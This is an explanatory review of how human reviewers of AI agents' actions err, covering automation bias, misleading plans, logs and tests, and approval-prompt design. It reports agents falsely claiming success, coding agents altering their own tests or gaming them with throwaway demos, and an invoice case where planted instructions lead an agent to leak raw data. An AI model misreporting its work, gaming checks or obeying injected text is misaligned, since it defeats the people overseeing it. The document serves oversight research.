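# Cognitive biases in people who review AI agents' proposed actions

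## What a reviewer of an AI agent has to judge

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. Many agents ask a person for permission before taking a step that affects the outside world. This reviewer approves, rejects or corrects what the agent proposes or has done. Research in aviation, medicine and psychology gives good reason to expect reviewers to make systematic mistakes, but most of it concerns people who judge cases or take advice from a machine. Studies of people who review agents' actions are newer and fewer, so many current claims about agent review are inferred from the older work.

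*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that is hard to judge. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and report to an outside auditor, who is to receive "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. An approval prompt then asks the reviewer to allow or deny sending report.csv to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but sending the file would break the one restriction the user set.

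To decide well, the reviewer has to know what the user originally allowed, exactly which tool, file and recipient the step involves, and how the agent made that file. The reviewer also has to know who wrote the account of the earlier steps, because a log of the agent's actual tool calls is better evidence than the agent's own description of them. And the reviewer needs some assurance that the action on the screen is the one that will run, since the two can differ. Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if the proposed call alone reveals it, as with a payment to a forbidden recipient, and cumulative if only the earlier steps reveal it. The report.csv request is cumulative, so the reviewer cannot detect the violation from the prompt alone.

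*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, the power to change the outcome, control over one's own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. Overseers need only enough knowledge to recognise a risk and pick a response that reduces it. Their power to change the outcome must be real. A stop button that does nothing, for example, gives them only a pseudo-option.

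### The plan, the action and the result

A person can review an agent's work before, during and after a run. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research interface of the same name that supports all three. In its example, an employee asks the agent to book a shuttle to work. The employee corrects the plan before the run so that it uses the right booking link and pick-up spot, approves the booking during the run, and afterwards checks that the agent booked the correct shuttle.

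A plan is easy to correct because the agent has not acted yet. But a plan is a list of intentions in ordinary language, and it cannot cover what the agent will find while carrying it out. In the invoice case, a plan to reconcile the invoices, write a report and send it would have looked sound, because the planted note turned up later.

A reviewer judges a proposed action before the agent takes it. The system's design determines which actions reach the reviewer. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system always asks the reviewer before uploading a file and never asks before scrolling a page. For "maybe" actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask, so the reviewer depends on the model to identify which of these need review.

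When the work is finished, the reviewer can read the trace (the record of the agent's plan, reasoning, steps and results) or ask the agent follow-up questions. This is when the reviewer has the most evidence and the least ability to act on it. A reviewer who opened report.csv after the auditor had received it would see what it contained too late to keep the rows private.

### Why an action is harder to judge than advice

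In a typical experiment on machine advice, software suggests a diagnosis, a risk score or a label, and a person decides what to do with it. The person's task changes in several ways when the software proposes an action instead.

An agent's mistakes can be permanent. *Never the Number* (2026) notes that a later correct figure can contradict a wrong one, whereas an executed action has already happened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists silent file deletion, unauthorised payments and the publication of private data among the risks.

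A reviewer can judge a risk score by itself, but whether an agent's step is right can depend on something that happened many steps earlier. Mitchell and colleagues argue that at each decision the reviewer must assess the step as an expert in the task would, foresee side effects, and keep track of the agent's plan, goal, current state and past actions. The reviewer is often also the user, with their own work to finish.

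A radiologist who receives an AI suggestion still has the image and can read it first. Someone reviewing an agent usually has what the agent's run left behind, and forming a fully independent view might mean redoing the work the agent was supposed to save them. A doctor who ignores advice can also fall back on their own opinion, but a reviewer who denies an action may be left with a half-finished job. Research on advice is still relevant, but the effects it measures could be larger or smaller with agents, so we can't assume the numbers will be the same.

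### Four ways the judgement goes wrong

A cognitive bias is usually defined as a systematic departure from the logical or statistical norms of good reasoning that makes judgement worse (*Clarifying the muddle*, 2026). A reviewer's random mistakes are therefore not a bias. Four things that researchers commonly list as biases recur in work on experts and machines. The agent examples below are illustrations, not findings.

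Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or missing what it fails to flag, despite other available evidence. It can lead to a commission error, in which the person follows a wrong cue. For example, the reviewer approves the email to the auditor even though the log on the same screen lists the raw rows. It can also lead to an omission error, in which the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. This happens when the agent deletes a backup folder without prompting the reviewer, who has the trace open but lets the deletion pass.

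The best-known demonstration of automation bias is a 1992 cockpit simulation by Mosier and colleagues, described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). An automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% complied, against 25% of those with a traditional checklist, so the automation plausibly accounts for the 50-point gap but not for every wrong shutdown. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017) reports errors of both commission and omission among 120 final-year medical students using a simulated prescribing system. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to give an alert, the students missed 28.7% more errors than with no software. Both studies are about advice,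 but the omission result should worry anyone who relies on an agent to decide when to ask for review.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first value, diagnosis or proposal one has seen. For example, an agent proposes a $480 refund, and the reviewer trims it to $450 although the company's policy supports $120.

Confirmation bias means seeking or weighting evidence to support a view one already holds. For example, a reviewer who thinks the agent has found the cause of a software bug might open the log entries that fit and skip the failed test that doesn't. Confirmation bias is easily confused with anchoring. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) separates them by mechanism. Anchoring gives an early cue too much weight, while confirmation bias affects how people search for and interpret further evidence. A reviewer can anchor on the $450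 refund without searching for any evidence.

Premature closure means accepting a conclusion before checking it and no longer examining the evidence. For example, a reviewer may see an approved recipient and click "allow" without opening the attachment. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (2026) disputes that premature closure is itself a bias.

Haste may be only part of the explanation for all four. Psychologists often distinguish fast thinking, which is automatic and relies on recognising patterns, from slow thinking, which is deliberate and effortful. Mitchell and colleagues hold that good oversight of agents needs slow thinking and that routine approvals invite fast thinking. This seems right but incomplete. In medicine, where researchers have examined the question most closely, a literature review by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), *Dual process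 models of clinical reasoning*, concludes that errors arise in both kinds of thinking and come more from missing knowledge than from faulty processing. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), attributes diagnostic failure about equally to biases and gaps in knowledge. If the same holds for agents, a reviewer can err by quickly approving a request that resembles yesterday's, but also by thinking hard about report.csv without knowing where its rows came from.

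### Four outcomes and two measures

Suppose for simplicity that every proposal is either bad, meaning harmful or forbidden, or good. With two possible responses there are four outcomes.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Bad proposal | Hit | Miss |
| Good proposal | False alarm | Correct approval |

The unsafe approval rate is the share of bad proposals that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of good proposals that they approve. A study needs both, because a reviewer who rejects everything has an unsafe approval rate of zero but makes the agent useless. Hossain and colleagues therefore report both in their approval study, which included the invoice case among its scenarios. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because, if one proposal in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who approves everything is 99% accurate.

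Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew up around the problem of spotting faint signals in noise, goes a step further. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for human oversight of AI. It separates how well a reviewer tells bad proposals from good ones (sensitivity, written d') from how readily the reviewer rejects (the criterion, written c). Let H be the share of bad proposals rejected and F the share of good ones rejected, so that the unsafe approval rate is 1 − H and the legitimate approval rate is 1 − F. Then:

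d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies left of the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is about −1.

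The model assumes that each proposal arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, and that the amounts for good and bad proposals form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Bad proposals arouse more suspicion on average, and d' is the distance between the two peaks. The reviewer rejects any proposal that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, and c is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The reviewer leans neither way when c is zero, leans toward rejecting when c is negative because the threshold is low, and leans toward approving when c is positive.

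Suppose one reviewer rejects 84% of bad proposals and 16% of good ones, which gives a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. A second rejects 98% of the bad and 50% of the good, which gives almost the same d' but a c of about −1. The second reviewer is about as good at telling bad proposals from good ones but more inclined to reject. A third rejects 10% of each, which gives a d' of 0, because the rejections are unrelated to quality, and a c of about 1.3. A rejection rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z-score, so researchers adjust it, commonly by adding half a case to the count and one case to the total. Six rejections out of six become 6.5 out of 7, or 93%. This adjustment can change d' considerably in studies with few trials per person.

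The sign of c depends on what a study counts as a hit. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts rejecting flawed work as a hit, as this report does, though its overseers are language models, not people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the opposite sign, so a negative c there means a tendency to accept the AI's advice.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why it is useful to measure people's sensitivity separately from their criterion, which is how much evidence they require before saying yes. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who received recommendations required less evidence before they declared a theme present. Accuracy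 scores alone would not have revealed this change. Judging sets of words is very different from reviewing invoices, and studies of agents would need to test whether an agent's proposal shifts a reviewer's criterion in the same way.

### When deferring counts as a bias

A lenient criterion can be appropriate. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, leaning towards acceptance improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. A miss also doesn't prove that the reviewer was biased. Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if accessible evidence contradicted the machine's cue. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on the instruments may show the bias, but a pilot who makes the same error without such evidence does not. Evidence is accessible if someone with the expertise the role demands could recognise the contradiction with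 proper effort. This excludes evidence that takes an unreasonable amount of work to reach. Errors made under an unreasonable workload are not automation bias either.

In the report.csv example, if the prompt shows only the tool, the recipient and the file name, and the reviewer has no practical way to look further, approving is an error but not automation bias. The fault lies in what the designers chose to show. If a short, readable log shows that the raw rows were copied and the reviewer never opens it, the error is what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, a failure to check. If the reviewer reads the entry, sees that it conflicts with "summary totals only", and approves anyway because the agent is usually right, the bias is strong.

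Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to an AI can be rational, particularly where the system reliably outperforms people on a task they cannot verify, but they deny that doubting one's own judgement is always enough to justify it. In their example, a loan officer hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy, then yields to an AI score despite knowing that the system's data underrepresent people with the applicant's type of income. The officer's low confidence does not remove this specific reason to distrust the score.

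Jovchevski and colleagues' argument is persuasive, but they use data less strictly than their definition requires. They cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's. This improved accuracy in 29 cases and reduced it in 38, which Jovchevski and colleagues count as automation bias. But the experts did not know at the time whether switching would help. Sorting the cases by outcome gives a useful measure of the harm from deferring. Showing that the 38 switches were biased would also require evidence that the tissue, and whatever the experts knew of the AI's reliability, favoured their first estimate when they switched.

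## Cues in plans, logs and summaries that mislead reviewers

A reviewer can check whether report.csv contains raw invoice rows by opening the file. However, people often judge an agent's work by cues instead, such as a well-written plan, a success message at the end of the log, or passing tests. A cue is any feature of what the reviewer sees that shifts their judgement, whether or not it bears on correctness.

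Using cues is sensible, since reviewers can't redo all of an agent's work. A cue is useful to the extent that it accompanies good work more often than bad. A success message is strong evidence if it ends 95% of correct runs and only 5% of failed ones, but it is no evidence if it ends 95% of both. Agents complicate this by writing many of the cues themselves.

### A sensible-looking plan

When a plan covers the request in sensible steps, a reviewer tends to infer that it will work and that the agent will follow it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. At least five relied on the plan when they reviewed finished work, trusting it to match what the agent would do and had done. One read the plan, objected to anything that looked wrong, and ignored what the agent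 did between the plan and the result. Another, who had found it too slow to watch every step, now settled the requirements, specification and task list in advance so that the agent could follow them blindly.

This shortcut has some merit, because reading a plan takes far less effort than reading code, and these developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which leave less room to stray. But some of them described agents that went off on tangents or forgot earlier decisions. Interviews can show how people reason about plans, but not how many errors they miss as a result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

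*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) finds that developers put most of their supervisory effort into planning so that they have less to supervise later. They kept the plan in view during the run rather than relying on the agent to remember it. One described agents as "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". These developers used the plan as an instruction to enforce, which is much less risky than using it afterwards as evidence of what the agent did.

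*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can tell a good plan from a bad one. In the experiment, 248 people recruited online used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. The agent wrote a plan and then turned each main step into a single action. Some participants could edit the plan and others had to accept it. Separately, some could approve or correct each action, while for others the agent ran unattended. Combining these conditions gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. Three of the six original plans were flawed.

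Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues report "calibrated" trust, the share of people who trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. In the two groups that could not edit, everyone saw the same plans, so subtraction gives the share who trusted each plan. On average, it was 87% for the three flawed plans and 87% for the three sound ones, so these participants were no better than chance at telling them apart.

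Some of that trust was reasonable, because a flawed plan did not always fail. In the credit card task, the plan scored 3 out of 5 for quality, yet the unattended agent got the right result 78% of the time. Trust was more clearly misplaced in the currency task. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step, which the system could turn into only one action. Every run with the unedited plan failed, but 89% of one group and 80% of the other trusted it. Although the tutorial had explained the one-action rule, participants had to apply it to a plan whose wording covered everything the user had asked for to catch the error.

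Letting people edit the plans did not improve their calibration, though participants who edited plans reported less confidence in them. Editing raised the success rate in the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it made some good plans worse. In an alarm-setting task, the agent got the right result 95% and 89% of the time in the two groups that could not edit, and 75% and 82% of the time in the two that could.

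The agent often failed even when its plan was sound. Of the 717 cases in which the final plan earned the top quality score, 235 still ended in a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. In the travel task the plan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that conflicted with the request. It succeeded 6% of the time when it planned and ran alone, and 23% when people could correct its actions. Across all tasks the agent succeeded with 1.8% of the worst plans, 59% of the middling ones and 67% of the best. A good plan is therefore only modest reassurance, though a bad one is a strong warning. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so these failure rates probably overstate those of current agents. The finding that people trusted flawed and sound plans equally depends less on the model.

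### A log line that reports success

A reviewer who reads "item added to cart" in a log usually infers that the item is in the cart. This inference is reasonable if the shop's system produced the line, but the agent's own description of the step can look identical.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface that shows an agent's browser beside a written trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience of agents. In the first study, participants thought aloud while running three tasks at once, then ran a task of their own choosing.

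The three tasks were to add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart, to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site and save the list to a file, and to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the person and the agent together got 1 of 9 pizza attempts wrong, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts.

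In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant read and believed it, but the browser showed that only two had gone into the cart. Because the contradicting evidence was easy to reach, this is a plausible case of automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, though it involves only one person and one order.

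The other two tasks went wrong differently. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent had not scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible. A log can mislead reviewers about such an omission even when every line is accurate, because it lists only what the agent did, and reviewers have to notice what the agent skipped. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices.

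The counts of 1, 5 and 10 are wrong outcomes, and they include some errors that participants noticed. Some participants saw a problem but could not fix it. Others saw one and did not act on it, such as the participant who remarked that the agent was not on the official website and then decided to trust it.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents report success when they have failed, which the paper calls false success. The study used two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic checks of the result. The first contains 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents built on eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures (36%), the closing message claimed that the agent had done what the customer wanted. This share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

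If all 8,146 conversations in which the agents succeeded ended with a success message, about 7% of all success messages were false. A reviewer who believed every success message would usually be right and rarely be corrected, and so would have little reason to start checking. That reviewer would also miss more than a third of all failures.

In the second benchmark, which covers personal apps such as email and payments, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani counted 1,879 failed runs with such a record, and 76% of them were marked as successes. The count excludes two of the four agent designs because they always recorded success when they finished, so their records don't show whether a run succeeded.

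False success was much rarer, at 3% of failures, in the one customer-service domain where the simulated customer could also check the system's state. Advani suggests that independent checking may reduce false claims but treats this as a hypothesis, because there was only one such domain, with 15 false successes.

### Passing tests

Software tests run the code and compare its behaviour with what it should do. A test result is stronger evidence than an agent's own report, because the code has to run to produce it. Reviewers infer from a row of passing tests that the code is correct.

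Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues relied on test results because they are quicker to read than code. One argued that nobody needs to look at the code if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests capture everything the product's designers want. The argument is sound, but those conditions are hard to meet, and several developers said the shortcut is only as good as the tests.

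Passing tests can mislead reviewers when the agent controls the tests. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns that coding agents may modify their own tests. An agent can also pass unmodified tests without doing the job. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes coding agents that had to build a software library (a reusable package of code). When they could check their work against the tests, they passed by building the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo, while the library was missing or unused.

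The same gap can occur outside software. Suppose an automatic check on the invoice agent confirms that report.csv exists, opens correctly and has totals that match the ledger. A file full of raw invoice rows could still pass, because none of the checks tests whether the file is restricted to summary totals. A reviewer should therefore ask what a check covers before accepting a pass.

Developers rely on tests partly because agents produce so much code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites a developer who went from a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users in which the most common worry, named by 13, was subtle bugs that pass review. Twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code. The survey did not measure error rates.

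One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes. If they run on similar models, or if the prompt itself is misleading, they may well make the same mistake. The developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* compared agents more safely by looking for disagreements, which exposed gaps in a plan. A disagreement shows that at least one agent is wrong or that the request is unclear.

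### Citations

A citation suggests that a source exists, that it supports the claim and that the system used it. Any of these can be false. The best evidence on how people respond to citations concerns chatbot answers, so applying it to agents is an inference.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Different groups saw answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant web pages or random ones taken from other people's questions. The researchers found the relevant pages with a web search after the chatbot had written its answer, so even these did not show where the answer came from.

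Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, just under 10%. Checking meant hovering the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. When participants checked random citations, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations.

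Ding and colleagues found that people who checked citations trusted the answers less. This fits the idea that an unchecked citation can reassure people and that the reassurance disappears when they check it. But the study does not show whether checking lowered their trust or doubt led them to check. The researchers favour the second explanation, following the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting people means not monitoring them.

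Screenshots that agents attach as proof of their work can mislead reviewers in a similar way. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, one participant accepted a wrong answer because "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". Real evidence for most of a task can distract reviewers from the part that lacks evidence.

### Fluent and confident wording

Clear, assured writing is often a sign that a person knows the subject. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so fluency is a much weaker sign of accuracy in their output. Mitchell and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that users take ChatGPT's fluent style as a sign of accuracy. In an experiment by He and colleagues, even the flawed plans were clearly structured and covered most of the request, and the researchers suspect this had a similar effect. One participant wrote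 that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

Confident wording would be a useful cue if agents sounded less sure when they were more likely to be wrong. In a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons around 10% of the time, and said its constant confidence made those cases impossible to spot.

The most detailed evidence on confident wording comes from AI judges, which companies use to check agents' work automatically. Advani had five language models read a sample of the customer-service conversations and judge whether the agent had completed the task. Advani scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The best judge reached 0.64, and giving judges the full specification of the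 task did not help. A simple statistical program that learned from the words in the closing messages scored 0.83, so the text did contain useful signs of failure.

The AI judges were responding to tone. Advani compared conversations that ended in confident claims of completion with conversations that ended in an admission of failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated the confident ones as more complete by 0.27 to 0.36, whatever the real outcome, so an agent that failed and admitted it looked worse than one that failed and claimed success. Whether human reviewers make the same mistake is an open question. If they do, a workplace that rewards agents for satisfying reviewers could end up favouring agents that hide their failures.

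Reading an agent's reasoning does not necessarily help a reviewer. Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false successes, and in those cases its reasoning tended to be a coherent argument that the requested action should have worked, with no check of whether it had.

### The long trace and the tidy summary

In the first of their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people dislike reading an agent's whole trace and do it badly, which limits its use as a remedy for unreliable cues. Nine of the 12 participants complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long or repetitive. One said that it was hard to go back after missing the moment to check. Many wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, which makes a long trace even harder to follow. A longer trace can also make the overseer stricter. When Chen and colleagues gave AI models more detailed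 traces to review, the models still caught nearly every error but wrongly rejected 60% of correct work, up from 39% with no trace.

A reviewer who relies on an agent's summary assumes that whatever it leaves out did not matter. That assumption fails when the agent has not noticed its own error, because it cannot include the error in the summary. One of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed would glance over the agent's reasoning, changes and closing summary to see that they matched. This can catch contradictions, but not errors in an account that is consistent.

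Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study compared three kinds of summary. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether an agent's finished answers to web research questions were correct. The Flowchart design showed the agent's main actions as linked boxes. The Citation design gave a short written justification, with phrases linked to screenshots. The Specification design listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, with ticks beside those met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants always had access to the full trace.

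| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants did worst on wrong answers when they used the Flowchart, which puts the most emphasis on the agent's process. The most common reason they accepted a wrong answer was that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can carry out a sensible step badly, and a diagram of the steps does not show how well it did each one.

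The Specification design did best but took longest. Participants found it disconnected from what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart design and two for the Citation design. Going back to the trace more often may be part of why the design worked. When participants ranked the designs alongside the full trace, they liked the full trace least on average, but those asked which display would best help them check the answer ranked it first.

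The comparison is only suggestive. Each design had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the errors in the Specification design may have been easier to spot. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, a small difference on which to base a choice of design.

For the third study, the researchers combined the most useful features in a new interface. It kept the full trace but added a list of requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted, and a list of assumptions. Clicking an item in either list took the reviewer to the relevant text or screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

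| Measure | Plain trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when a wrong answer was caught | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when a wrong answer was accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in units of how much individual results vary. This makes it possible to compare effects on measures as different as seconds and confidence ratings. For two groups of results with averages M₁ and M₂, sizes n₁ and n₂, and a pooled standard deviation s, which is the typical spread within the groups:

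g = J × (M₂ − M₁) / s, where J ≈ 1 − 3 / [4(n₁ + n₂) − 9]

The factor J shrinks the result slightly, because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For the confidence ratings on wrong answers that people accepted, the averages differ by 1.18 points and the pooled standard deviation is about 1.35, which gives 0.88. Each interface had 11 such ratings, so J is about 0.96 and g is 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The negative sign on the time result means that people were faster with the new interface.

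The study had only 12 people, so its confidence intervals (the ranges of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) are wide. For accuracy, the interval runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study cannot show that the interface made no difference. The time saving could be large, or there could be none. Only the interval for the rise in confidence excludes zero, and only just. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 22 ratings as independent when some came from the same people. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.18 with two separate groups, researchers would need roughly 480 people in each. Having everyone use both interfaces reduces that number, but not to 12.

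According to counts reconstructed from the published percentages and averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with the plain trace and the same number with the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the plain trace and none with the new interface.

More worryingly, with the new interface, people who accepted a wrong answer were no longer less confident than people who accepted a right one. With the plain trace, the first group's average confidence rating was 3.64 and the second's was 5.05, so an organisation could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 and 4.71.

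Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks marking requirements as met might have raised participants' confidence. The researchers prepared the requirement lists by hand but followed the agent's own account, so the interface showed a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

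These participants judged finished answers, with about five minutes for each and free use of a web browser, and many redid the task. Someone approving a proposed action will often have less time and less information, especially if the approval prompt leaves out the earlier steps. I infer that the tension between length and omission would be at least as strong there.

In the invoice case, a list of requirements could include "summary totals only" and mark it as contradicted, so the reviewer would see the violation in one line. But this works only if the mark is based on something other than the agent's own account, such as a program that opens report.csv and looks for individual invoice rows. If the agent fills in the checklist itself, the reviewer may see the restriction marked as met when the agent is about to break it.

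## What approval prompts show and how often they appear

An approval prompt usually describes one step of a long job and interrupts whatever the reviewer is doing. Even a careful reviewer will probably approve a step if the prompt leaves out the fact that makes the step wrong. A reviewer who has already seen dozens of harmless prompts may approve the next one without reading it. Most of the evidence on both problems comes from people who use or supervise agents, but one experiment used images of blood cells and bears on agents only by inference.

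### Evidence the prompt leaves out

Coding agents do much of their work by running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. The approval prompt shows the command but not its effect on the user's files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of running a project's setup script. The command is one short, familiar line, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

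Longer commands aren't necessarily clearer. In another of their examples, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The prompt shows a chained script that checks whether the file exists, edits it and searches the result. The user can choose to allow this and never be asked again about that editing command. Someone who wants one word changed can therefore give up the chance to review later edits to other files.

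Reviewers use rules of thumb when prompts leave out information. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to allow an action that only reads data, and 81.3% were more willing when the action had a clearly bounded scope. About two thirds were less willing when a request didn't fit the task.

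These rules are sensible, but a reviewer can apply them to a single step without learning how the agent got there. For example, sending report.csv to the auditor fits the task and involves one file and one approved recipient. Reading can also be harmful, since nobody can undo it once an agent has read a password.

### Four prompts for the same decisions

Hossain and colleagues measured how much reviewers improve when the prompt supplies the missing evidence. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each participant decided on 12 proposed actions, making 960 decisions across all participants. Six of the actions were acceptable and six broke the user's restrictions. The tasks covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some had 12 steps. Two thirds of the bad proposals were cumulative,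 meaning reviewers could spot the violation only by looking at the earlier steps.

The conventional prompt briefly described the action. An action-grounded version added the exact arguments the tool would receive, such as the file and the recipient. The chronological log also included the user's original authorisation and every recorded event.

The fullest interface, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, held the same facts as the log but arranged them around the outcome. It showed the user's restriction verbatim, the exact pending transfer, and, just above the decision buttons, the combined effect. In the invoice case, it displayed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this violated the restriction, "summary totals only", so participants still had to compare the two themselves.

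| Interface | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Median decision time | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

The last two columns are calculated here from the study's counts.

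Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding facts. The rate fell 22.5 points from the conventional prompt to the log, and another 8.3 points from the log to the ledger. Scores on questions about what was going on rose from 57.1% with the conventional prompt to 76.7% with the log and 81.7% with the ledger.

Many of the 66 unsafe approvals with the conventional prompt were probably not automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because the screen didn't show the evidence against the action. The 39 unsafe approvals with the log are more likely to be automation bias, since the log included an entry with that evidence, although a reviewer can reasonably overlook one entry in a long list.

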